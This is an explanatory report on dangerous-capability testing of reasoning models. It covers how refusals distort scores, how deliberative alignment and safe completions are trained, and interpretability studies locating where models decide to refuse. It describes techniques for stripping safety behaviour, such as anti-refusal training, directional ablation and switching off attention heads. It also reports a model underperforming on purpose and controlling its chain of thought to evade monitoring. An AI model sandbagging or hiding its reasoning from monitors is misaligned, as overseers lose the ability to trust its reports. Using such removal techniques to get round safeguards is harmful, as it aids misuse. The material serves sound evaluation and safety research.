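# Removing safety behaviour from reasoning models for dangerous-capability testing

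## Why capability tests need a model that does not refuse

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one small piece at a time, each piece depending on the text before it. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write an extended chain of thought before its final answer. The chain of thought is the text between the user's prompt and that answer, and users often never see it. In it the model breaks a problem into steps, tries an approach, catches an error and tries something else. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) attributes this behaviour to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards outputs which score well. (A system card is the document in which a developer sets out the tests and safeguards of a new model.)

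Developers also train these models to refuse some requests. A refusal is a reply that withholds some or all of what the user asked for. Partial refusals are easy to overlook because the model still replies, often politely and at length, but leaves out the details that matter.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how far a model could help someone cause severe harm, such as with a biological weapon or an attack on computer networks. Most such tests use stand-ins for the harmful task, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, or a practice computer for the model to break into. The developer compares the score with a threshold, often the performance of human experts. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model is "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It is "Critical" if it can help an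 expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. The level determines which safeguards the company must have in place, so an error in the score can lead to the wrong safeguards.

### How a refusal distorts the score

Capability tests usually score a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer, even if the model could have answered correctly.

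In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a reasoning model whose weights the company planned to publish. The safety-trained model scored 0.0 on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to comply, so the score did not measure its knowledge. Human experts scored about 20%. After further training that rewarded compliance and also improved the model's biology, gpt-oss scored higher than the experts. Wallace and colleagues attributed such gains partly to the end of the refusals and partly to new skill, so not all of the increase reflects ability the model already had. Similarly, on questions of the same type, the versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini intended for release refused every operational planning step, while versions without refusal training scored above 20% in each category.

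The distortion is usually smaller and harder to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two figures for each of four biology tests, one with refusals marked as failures and one with refusals marked as successes:

| Test | Refusals count as failures | Refusals count as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
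| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The choice does not affect the verdict on three of the tests, but it does on the 60-question test of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63.33%. It refused or gave an incomplete reply on another 16, and counting those as correct raises its score to 90%. Its real score is between 63% and 90%, depending on how many of the 16 it could have answered, and the threshold falls within that range.

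Another convention drops the refused questions from the count, which gives a refusal-corrected score, here 38 out of 44, or about 86%. If a model answers a share *c* of the questions correctly and refuses a share *r*, its score is *c* when refusals count as wrong, *c* + *r* when they count as correct, and *c*/(1 − *r*) when they are dropped. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for biological risk, reported several refusal-corrected scores. This method assumes that the refused questions were about as hard as the others. The assumption is doubtful, because a model tends to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and nobody can check the assumption while the model keeps refusing.

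Marking refusals as successes also gives a higher adjusted score to a model that refuses more, so better safety training can look like greater capability. OpenAI reports that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of the tests, and it attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. Adjusting scores this way can put bounds on a capability, but to measure it, the evaluator needs answers to the questions that the released model declines.

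Some capability tests draw few or no refusals. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss never refused on their cybersecurity tests and that o3 refused only 0.7% of the time, so they used the ordinary o3 for that comparison. Most of their biology tests also drew few refusals, because the questions were harmless stand-ins. Refusals were common on the one set that asked about threats directly. An evaluator can avoid refusals by asking milder questions, but those questions are less closely connected with the harm.

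### Who gets past a refusal

A refusal prevents harm only as long as it holds, so testers also need to know what the model could write if it did not refuse. A user may find a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the model's safety training, or may split a forbidden request into pieces that each look innocent. Someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Anyone can do the same with an open-weight model, because the developer has published the weights for download.

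Wallace and colleagues consider it a key flaw that many safety reports on open-weight models cover only the released version. In their own study, they assumed an adversary with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of millions of dollars. For o3, whose weights OpenAI had not published, they used a version without refusals to approximate the most a misuser could obtain by jailbreaking the model or splitting up requests.

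Even that version may understate the worst case. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompting, more training or longer runs could bring out more capability. Refusals lower the measured capability further, by an amount the evaluator does not know.

### Safeguards around the model and safeguards in its weights

The location of a safeguard determines what an evaluator has to remove. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) separates "model-level mitigations", such as safety training, from "product-level" ones, such as confining a coding agent to an isolated computing environment.

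System-level safeguards, such as filters, classifiers and controls on user accounts, operate around the model. For Astra, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower monitoring model assigns the response to a risk category and blocks it if the risk is high. For some uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while generating text, and hold back the output while a separate check runs. These safeguards don't change the model's weights, and OpenAI can switch them off, as it did for SecureBio's capability tests.

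Anthropic, a rival developer, uses this separation in its products. Its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model. Fable has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos has the relevant ones lifted. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the same arrangement in a later version, where the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards.

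A model-level safeguard is safety behaviour trained into the weights, so it remains when every filter is off. OpenAI graded Astra's own replies to severe biological prompts, without counting the effect of the monitors, and scored them 0.998 out of 1 for safety, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator who only has the classifiers switched off would therefore still be testing a model that withholds nearly all help on such prompts.

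To get a model that does not refuse, researchers have to train refusal out, edit it out or start from a copy that never had it. Anti-refusal training, the method of Wallace and colleagues, rewards the model for complying with requests it used to refuse. Directional ablation edits the model by suppressing one direction in its internal activations that researchers have associated with refusal. Starting from an earlier copy makes removal unnecessary, provided that the developer kept one that is otherwise as capable as the finished model.

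The two kinds of safeguard overlap somewhat. OpenAI trained Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary, which the company can tighten for accounts it considers risky. The refusal behaviour is in the model's weights, but OpenAI decides from outside the model when to tighten it. Relaxing the boundary leaves Astra's standard refusals in place.

A helpful-only model is trained to comply with all requests, including harmful ones. An unrestricted variant is any version supplied for testing with some or all safeguards removed, so the term means little unless someone specifies which ones. It could describe a model with its filters off and its refusals intact. Even "helpful-only" can be used loosely. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) mentions "a helpful-only variant with reduced safety training", which doesn't specify how much safety training remained.

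### Reporting results before and after mitigations

A score from a helpful-only model overstates the danger in ordinary use, because most people will only ever use the model with its safeguards on. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, therefore asked developers to publish results from both before and after mitigations. The evaluation before mitigations shows what would be at stake if the safeguards failed, but not whether they work. That requires the evaluation after mitigations, which tests whether the safeguards hold up under attack. On its own, however, this second evaluation can make a model look safe merely because it is not very capable, and its safeguards may then prove too weak for a more capable successor.

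FAR.AI illustrated this with four models of the time. It had no access to versions without mitigations, so it measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. It then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75% on knowledge, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other three with fewer than 15%. Testing only knowledge would have put o1 level with GPT-4o, while testing only compliance would have grouped it with the two weaker models, even though someone who stole o1's weights would gain much more than from stealing theirs. FAR.AI called its cut-offs (60% accuracy, 20% compliance) arbitrary and described the exercise as a proof of concept.

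The same proposal surveyed what developers then published. OpenAI had reported results for o1 from both before and after mitigations. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models without defining the term, and had given no results after mitigations. Google had reported only results after mitigations for Gemini 1.5, and FAR.AI found no safety evaluation at all for DeepSeek's R1. The proposal also recommended giving government institutes access to models without mitigations, under strict security, so that someone other than the developer could check the claims.

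Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved in this direction, though unevenly. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports results on covert influence campaigns for two versions of the model. The helpful-only version remained well below the capability needed to run a campaign autonomously, and the fully trained version refused. For Astra, OpenAI kept the safety-trained model for the four High-level tests and adjusted for refusals, as in the table above. It used a helpful-only version for the Critical level, explaining that it had deliberately trained its models to refuse in many of those areas.

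Where OpenAI published results for both versions, the helpful-only model did not always score higher. In predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein, it scored 0.35 and the standard Astra scored 0.40. In predicting which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells, it scored 0.45 and the standard Astra scored 0.42. All four scores are below OpenAI's thresholds, and the gaps are small enough that chance may explain them. But a helpful-only model is trained differently, so it may differ from the original in more than refusal.

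### The difficulty peculiar to reasoning models

That last point matters more for reasoning models than for others. OpenAI trains its reasoning models through deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall the company's written safety rules and reason from them in the chain of thought. OpenAI presents this as a benefit of reasoning, because a model that can work through a hard problem can also work through a policy and apply it to a request. The safety deliberation, in which the model weighs whether to comply, therefore appears in the same text as its work on the answer, and the same weights generate both.

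A developer may be able to remove the safety deliberation without harming the model's problem-solving. But if the removal damages the reasoning, the helpful-only model will score too low, and the evaluator will again underestimate the danger, this time without any refusals that would reveal the problem. Some of the deliberation may also survive the removal and make the answers shorter, vaguer or less accurate, while every question still counts as answered.

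## How models are trained to reason about safety rules

Developers first taught language models safe behaviour by example. Human or AI raters used the developer's written rules to mark which answers were acceptable, and training made the model more likely to produce such answers. The model never received the rules and had to infer them from the examples. It also had to answer immediately, even in complicated cases. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar et al., 2024) attributes many failures of the time to these two limits, including successful jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests. The paper's remedy, also called deliberative alignment, was used by OpenAI for its first reasoning models, the o-series, which includes o1 and o3.

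### The written rules

OpenAI calls its written safety rules the safety specification. They include a content policy for each category of risk, such as self-harm, extremism or illicit behaviour, and style guidelines for the reply. A content policy sorts requests into those the model should answer, those it should refuse, and those that need a "safe completion", a careful reply for when neither a full answer nor a refusal is appropriate. The policy on illicit behaviour, for example, allows a historical description of a crime but not instructions for committing one. The style guidelines for refusals allow only a short apology and a short statement that the model cannot help.

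Each detailed policy is 5,000 to 10,000 tokens long (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes). Together, the policies would not fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Guan and colleagues therefore assembled a shorter specification for each training prompt, with full detail on the relevant category and an outline of the others.

### From the rules to the weights

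According to *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the method, training starts from a reasoning model that OpenAI has trained to be helpful "without any safety-relevant data". Testing this earlier model would make it unnecessary to remove safety behaviour from the finished one. The earlier model may be less capable, though, because the later stages also include training on ordinary tasks.

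The first step is to generate examples. Guan and colleagues took conversations that each ended with a user's message and were labelled by safety category. They added the matching specification to the prompt, with an instruction to cite the relevant passages and decide whether to comply, refuse or give a safe completion. The starting model, not a human, then wrote both a chain of thought that discussed the rules and an answer.

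Next, the researchers filter the examples with a second reasoning model, the judge. They give it the specification, the conversation, the chain of thought and the answer, and it rates both the answer and the quality of the reasoning. It rates each example several times, and only the lowest score counts, because any single rating may miss a fault. Some conversations come with a label for the ideal response. Because this label may be wrong, the researchers present it to the judge as another AI's opinion and ask the judge to agree or disagree and give reasons. They keep the examples with high scores.

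They then removed the specification from the prompts and trained the starting model to reproduce the chains of thought and answers from the conversations alone. This method, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts a model's weights until its output resembles a set of examples. Without the rules in the prompt, the model can reproduce a discussion of them only if its weights store their content.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model generates chains of thought and answers for another set of safety prompts, and the judge scores the answers against the specification. This time, Guan and colleagues hid the chain of thought from the judge to reduce the chance of encouraging deceptive reasoning. If the judge rewarded chains of thought that looked careful, the model could learn to generate careful-looking text that had little to do with how it arrived at the answer. OpenAI used the supervised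 stage for all its o-series models and added this reward for o1 and o3-mini.

Only the supervised stage directly trains the model's reasoning about safety rules, by having the model imitate examples. During reinforcement learning, that reasoning can change in any way that leads to higher-scoring answers.

### A borderline request, worked through

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks o1 to translate into Spanish a sentence requesting a sexual story involving an animal. In its chain of thought, o1 cites a policy against such content in any form. The specification also has an exception for transformations, which allows the model to translate, summarise or rephrase text the user supplied, even where it should not have written that text itself.

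The chain of thought begins with the ban, followed by the observation that the user wants a translation and not the story, and then the exception. The next step is a doubt about whether the exception covers material that the policy treats so strictly. The chain then returns to the exception, with text presented as quotations from the policy, and ends with the conclusion that a faithful translation creates no new disallowed content. The answer contains only the Spanish sentence.

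In another, much simpler example from o1, a user asks how to make a convincing copy of a disabled person's parking placard. In its chain of thought, the model identifies this as forgery, states that the policy requires a refusal, and stops there. It only has to apply one rule, whereas in the translation example it had to weigh two rules against each other.

### Results in 2024

Guan and colleagues compared three o-series models with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without an extended chain of thought. Higher scores are better throughout:

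| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult requests for disallowed content | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (StrongREJECT) | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Harmless questions that sound dangerous (XSTest) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Transformations of text the user supplied | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Style of safe completions on self-harm | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

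The jailbreak score counts only the most effective tenth of the attacks on each prompt. The style score for o1-preview is very low because OpenAI rewrote the style guidelines after training the model.

The models became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, although a model can easily improve at one by getting worse at the other. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.94 on the harmless questions, slightly better than o1, but 0.05 on resisting jailbreaks. When the researchers let o1 use more computation for its chain of thought, it resisted jailbreaks better and followed the complicated style rules for medical and legal advice more closely. Its other scores hardly changed, so reasoning seems to help with safety mainly in difficult cases.

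These figures compare different models, though, and o1 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training.

### The model without safety training

To isolate the effect of each stage, Guan and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller model based on o1-mini. One had safety data in both stages, one only in supervised training, one only in reinforcement learning, and one in neither. The version with safety data in both stages did much better on disallowed content, response style and jailbreaks than the version with none, but it also refused more harmless requests. The versions with safety data in one stage fell in between. The researchers concluded that supervised training gives the model a strong tendency to reason about safety and that reinforcement learning makes this reasoning more effective.

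A model without safety training was also given a summary of all the policies in its prompt. It followed them less well than the fully trained version, and in many cases less well than the version trained on safety data only in the supervised stage. Access to the rules was therefore not enough to produce the behaviour.

The version with no safety training is the natural benchmark for removal, because complete removal should produce something like it. Further tests give numbers for such a model:

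| Measure | No safety training | Full safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the right policy when it should refuse | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Cites the right policy when it should give a safe completion | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Cites the right policy when it should comply | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Resists jailbreaks written in code | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Resists jailbreaks in other languages | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The untrained model's scores are well above zero. Guan and colleagues give two reasons for its refusals and mentions of policy. Pretraining, the first stage of training on a huge body of text, had included some safety-related material, and their classifier was lenient, counting a remark that illegal content isn't allowed as a reference to the policy. The score of 0.65 is still surprisingly high, because a model passed the test on a forbidden request only if it refused every coded version of it. A small model may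 fail to decode some messages, and a grader could mistake its muddled replies for refusals.

A model may therefore still refuse some requests after the effects of its safety training are gone. A few residual refusals, meaning refusals that remain after someone has tried to remove a model's safety behaviour, could come from pretraining rather than from a failed removal. The four-way comparison covered disallowed content, style, jailbreaks and unnecessary refusals, but not how well a model solves hard scientific problems.

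To test how widely the training generalises, the researchers also trained a version on English-only safety data with no coded messages. It scored 0.97 on coded jailbreaks and 0.69 on jailbreaks in other languages, about the same as the version trained on all the data.

### Safe completions

The early specification reserved safe completions for sensitive subjects such as self-harm and medical advice. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI extended them to most of its safety training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that choosing between full help and outright refusal works badly for dual-use subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be harmless and a detailed one dangerous. The older approach also depended heavily on how a request was worded. In one example from *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), o3 fully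 answered a neutrally worded question but refused to give the same information when the wording was more suspicious.

The new method keeps the supervised stage of deliberative alignment but offers the model three ways to respond. It can answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a reason and suggest alternatives. The larger change is in reinforcement learning. Previously the reward depended on whether the model had refused correctly. Now one reward model scores the answer's safety, *s*, and another its helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

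*r* = *h* × *s*

In an invented example, a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. This trains the model to give the most helpful answer it safely can. As in deliberative alignment, the scores depend only on the prompt and the final answer.

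OpenAI changed the specification to match. Its policy on illicit behaviour used to depend on whether the user was asking for instructions, and now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A question about how car thieves work now gets a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states an intention to do harm, the model should still refuse, even when the information would otherwise be acceptable.

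Yuan and colleagues tested the change on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, with two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 showed larger gains over o3, but those two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the first two models were equally safe, and the one trained on safe completions was about half a point more helpful.

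Safe completions are better for ordinary users, but they make capability tests harder to interpret. Old-style refusals are easy to count because the guidelines prescribe little more than an apology. A safe completion is often a partial refusal, and if the grader marks it wrong, the evaluator cannot easily tell whether the model left out a detail or did not know it. Correcting the score for refusals does not solve this problem, because a safe completion counts as an answer.

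GPT-5's unsafe answers to the biology prompts also tended to be less harmful than o3's. Yuan and colleagues rated 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, and describe this as failing "softer". Even an unsafe answer may therefore understate the model's capability.

It is sometimes clear that a model has left information out. Training rewards refusals that include an explanation, and in one sample GPT-5's chain of thought lists the details to leave out before the model declines to provide them. But a partial answer can earn a high reward without indicating what is missing, and an evaluator who sees only final answers has no list of omitted details to check them against.

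### Current practice at OpenAI and elsewhere

OpenAI's 2026 system cards describe its training more briefly. The GPT-6 Astra card repeats a passage from the GPT-5 card that says reasoning lets the models follow "specific guidelines and model policies". OpenAI adds that it uses many varied worked examples to teach Astra its Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. This description is consistent with deliberative alignment but too general to show that OpenAI still uses the 2024 procedure.

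The main safety metric for Astra is its safe completion rate, the share of responses and actions that the policies do not prohibit. Both a refusal and a careful partial answer can count as safe, so the rate does not measure how often the model gives each. Safe completions have not replaced refusals, since OpenAI also trained Astra before release to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably.

The chain of thought has become a less reliable way to tell whether a model is withholding help. OpenAI found that Astra could control its chain of thought better than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests, according to its system card, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz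 in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

There is less evidence about other developers. Guan and colleagues claimed in 2024 that theirs was the first method to teach a model the text of its safety specification and train it to reason from that text. They contrasted it with Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. Training then uses the revised answers but discards the criticism, so the model does not learn to generate the reasoning. This description comes from a competitor and concerns a method from 2022, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic does now. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer answers that follow policy and are more helpful, which resembles the aim of safe completions.

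Academic researchers have also moved toward safe answers that explain and offer alternatives, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of this work. Some of it produces such answers by steering the model's internal activations while it generates text. A model can therefore give careful partial answers without being trained to reason about a written policy, so an evaluator cannot tell from such answers which method the developer used.

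### Two predictions about removal

The way OpenAI trains these models supports two opposite expectations about how difficult the safety behaviour is to remove.

On one view, safety behaviour should be difficult to remove because it is spread through the model's reasoning. In the translation example, the model compares a request with a rule, finds an exception and checks whether the exception applies. It may use a similar skill to decide whether a laboratory method suits a particular sample. Longer reasoning made o1 safer on difficult cases, and safety training in English carried over to other languages, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of forbidden requests. If so, an intervention strong enough to stop every refusal would also lower scores on harmless problems, while a weaker one would leave the model holding back on the cases that take the most thought.

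On the other view, removal should be easy because the reasoning only recites a learned rule. The parking-placard example seems to fit this view, since the chain of thought names the offence, states the policy and stops. The starting model could reason before it had any safety training, and OpenAI then taught it to cite policy by having it imitate examples. Suppressing that behaviour might return the model to something like its earlier state, with its problem-solving intact and its refusals as low as those of the version that never had safety training.

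A model may have decided to refuse before it generates the text that appears to reach the decision, so the wording of its chain of thought cannot show whether it weighs safety rules or only recites them. Better evidence comes from experiments that look for when the model decides, and from retraining, such as Wallace and colleagues' work on gpt-oss. Models may also need to weigh the rules only for ambiguous requests, with recitation enough for blatant ones. That would complicate capability testing, because Yuan and colleagues found that most high-risk biology questions are ambiguous and dual-use.

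## Where in its reasoning a model decides to refuse

A chat model without a chain of thought has to settle whether to refuse before its first word, because refusals and answers begin differently. A reasoning model may generate dozens of sentences first, and the outcome could become fixed at any point: while the model processes the prompt, early or late in the chain of thought, or at the switch from the chain to the answer. ("Decide" here means only that the outcome has become fixed.)

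Where the model decides to refuse matters for both predictions about removal, because researchers could change a decision made at one point without changing the rest of the reasoning, but they couldn't do that with a decision that forms over many sentences.

### Fixing the chain of thought

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open-weight models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* Three learned to reason by distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate text from a larger one. Two of these imitated DeepSeek's R1, and the third, Qwen3-8B, imitated a larger Qwen model. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, is the smaller of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, with about 20 billion weights. It is the only one of the four with deliberative alignment, so its results matter most here.

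The researchers generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain, for up to 25 answers per prompt. Their main set had 1,946 prompts from five public benchmarks, some clearly harmful and some borderline. For this test they added 500 borderline prompts because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the others. An automatic grader without access to the chain scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing reply.

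They then compared the standard deviation of the scores within each chain with the standard deviation across all of a prompt's answers. Standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose a prompt has two chains, and all five answers after the first chain score 0 while all five after the second score 1. The standard deviation is 0 within each chain but 0.5 across all ten answers, so the outcome depends entirely on which chain the model generated. If each chain had led to a mixture of refusals and compliant answers, the two figures would have been close. If all ten answers had been refusals, the comparison would not show whether the model had decided before the chain or reached the same decision in both.

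| Model | Average score | Spread across all answers to a prompt | Spread once the chain is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

With the chain of thought fixed, GPT-OSS-20B was almost perfectly consistent in whether it refused or complied. In the other models, the spread fell by 38% to 49%.

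Some of that fall would appear even if the chain had no influence. If one answer in 25 complies by chance, the standard deviation is about 0.20 across all 25 answers but averages only 0.08 within the five chains (0.4 for one and 0 for the other four). Chance could therefore explain part of the drop in the distilled models, but not GPT-OSS-20B's fifteenfold drop. It also cannot explain why every model had some prompts on which the scores split about evenly overall but hardly varied within a chain.

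On most prompts, GPT-OSS-20B's answers agreed whichever chain it generated, so there was little spread to begin with. A complete chain also normally includes a conclusion, such as a statement that the model must refuse, so the test shows that the answer follows the chain but not which part of the chain determined it.

### Regenerating the chain sentence by sentence

To find where in its reasoning a model decides to refuse, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept the first sentence of a reasoning chain, had the model regenerate the rest ten times, and scored the answers. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. Once the ten answers agree, the sentences kept so far determine the outcome.

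The test covered 32 prompts for each of two models, including only prompts on which the chain clearly made the difference. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the answers came to agree early, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, agreement grew gradually over the chain.

Whether the distilled model refused depended heavily on its opening sentence. In one example, an opening that described someone asking about identity theft led to refusal in all 15 continuations. Another opening on the same subject, which treated the crime as a problem to work out, led to an average score of 0.98. The two openings had nearly the same effect on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with averages of 0.13 and 1.00. Both models may have picked up these associations from R1, but the researchers did not test R1.

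They suggest that a distilled model may learn to imitate deliberation without learning to use it. That would limit how much researchers can learn about a model like o3 from distilled models. But GPT-OSS-20B is also more than twice as large as R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of size.

### Predicting the outcome before the reasoning starts

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for the decision to refuse in models' activations. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning on thousands of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound risky. An answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four automatic classifiers judged it to be one. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal from the activations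 at the first token of the chain of thought.

The probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model and the type of prompt. This is the probability that the probe gave a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen prompt that the model eventually refused than to a randomly chosen prompt that it answered. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe's yes-or-no predictions were right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and answers weighted equally.

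A second probe, given only the first word of the chain, scored close to 0.5 for most models and 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B. The word itself was therefore almost useless as a predictor, and the information was in the activations. In further probes on the prompt itself, the signal was weak through most of the text and rose sharply near the end.

Still, predicting refusal from the activations at that point does not show that the model has already decided to refuse. The activations also reflect the content of the request, and a blatant request is likely to end in refusal even if the model decides later. The first-word control does not rule this out, because it leaves out the prompt.

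*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, a preprint by Reblitz-Richardson (2026), also examined the last position before a model starts its output. In four open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-20B, activations there varied along only about 8 to 15 independent dimensions, far fewer than at ordinary words in the prompt. A refusal signal confined to so few dimensions would be easy to edit. But Reblitz-Richardson also reports that reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B's chain of thought could switch the model into or out of a refusal, so the early signal did not always determine whether it refused.

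### How much the later thinking changes

Ri and colleagues next cut chains of thought off after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and made the model answer immediately. They generated eight answers after each cut and measured how much these disagreed. On their scale, 0 means unanimity and eight coin tosses would average 0.875. Disagreement was already below 0.2 in every model at the 20% cut, and it fell further at later cuts. They conclude that the outcome rarely changes after about the first 20% of the chain.

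The measure is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears, because it is based only on whether answers after the same cut agree with each other, not on whether they match the answers after a later cut. If a model complied eight times after 20% of the chain and refused eight times at the end, disagreement would be zero at both points.

To test whether thinking changes a model's decision to refuse, Ri and colleagues generated 32 answers per prompt with thinking and 32 without, and took the majority outcome for each set. The two outcomes matched for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Thinking made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more often, both rightly and wrongly, and made the other three models comply more often. No model made better decisions on both harmful and harmless prompts with thinking on.

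The researchers also examined passages that look like deliberation. Three large language models labelled every sentence in about 2,000 reasoning chains as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. For each swing from one leaning to the other, the researchers generated 100 answers from the text before it and 100 from the text after it.

About 74% of the swings occurred when the outcome was already locked, meaning that at least 95% of the answers from the preceding text went the same way. Most swings had no statistically significant effect. Among those that did, 87% to 98% moved the answers in the direction the text suggested. The number of swings differed widely between models:

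| Model | Swings per chain | Swings per chain with a significant effect | Share with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

GPT-OSS-20B wavered least, but its swings were the most likely to affect the answer. Deliberative alignment may have made the model deliberate less about safety while connecting that deliberation more closely with the answer, but a comparison of four models that differ in many ways cannot establish this. Even in GPT-OSS-20B, a swing that affected the answer occurred only about once in eleven chains.

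### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from answers to ordinary ones. They then used it to estimate the probability of refusal at every token in the chain of thought. In reasoning models with weak safety training, this estimate rose and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply in the last few tokens of the thinking, where fixed marker text closes the chain, and the models complied. Safer models, including Phi-4 and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

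The drop seems to contribute to the harmful answers. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a few attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off some of these heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. Cutting the thinking short also made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent.

The high score before the drop is harder to interpret, because in the probe's training data every refusal followed a harmful request and every answer followed an ordinary one. The probe may have learned to detect harmful requests rather than upcoming refusals.

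A small experiment on a medical model shows that a model can recognise danger without refusing. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports that signs of concern about safety appeared while the model was still reading 11 of the 14 requests it later refused, and for none of 20 harmless requests. Signs of refusal appeared mainly once it began to answer. On some other unsafe requests, the same signs of concern appeared but the model complied. The plateau in the cliff study could therefore be recognition of danger that never led to a refusal.

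In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared distilled versions of R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families and found a drop at the start of the chain instead of the end. Both kinds of model showed a refusal signal while processing harmful prompts, but in the reasoning models it fell sharply at the first generated token. Starting the chain with a single word about safety cut harmful compliance from 37% to 4% in one model and from 49% to 20% in another.

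The difference in location may come from how the two studies measured the signal, not from the choice of models, since both studied the same distilled models. Yang and colleagues compared the signal's strength with its strength in an ordinary chat model, whereas Yin and colleagues used a probe trained on final tokens. The signal could also weaken when generation starts, recover while the model discusses the request and fall again at the end, but neither study tests this.

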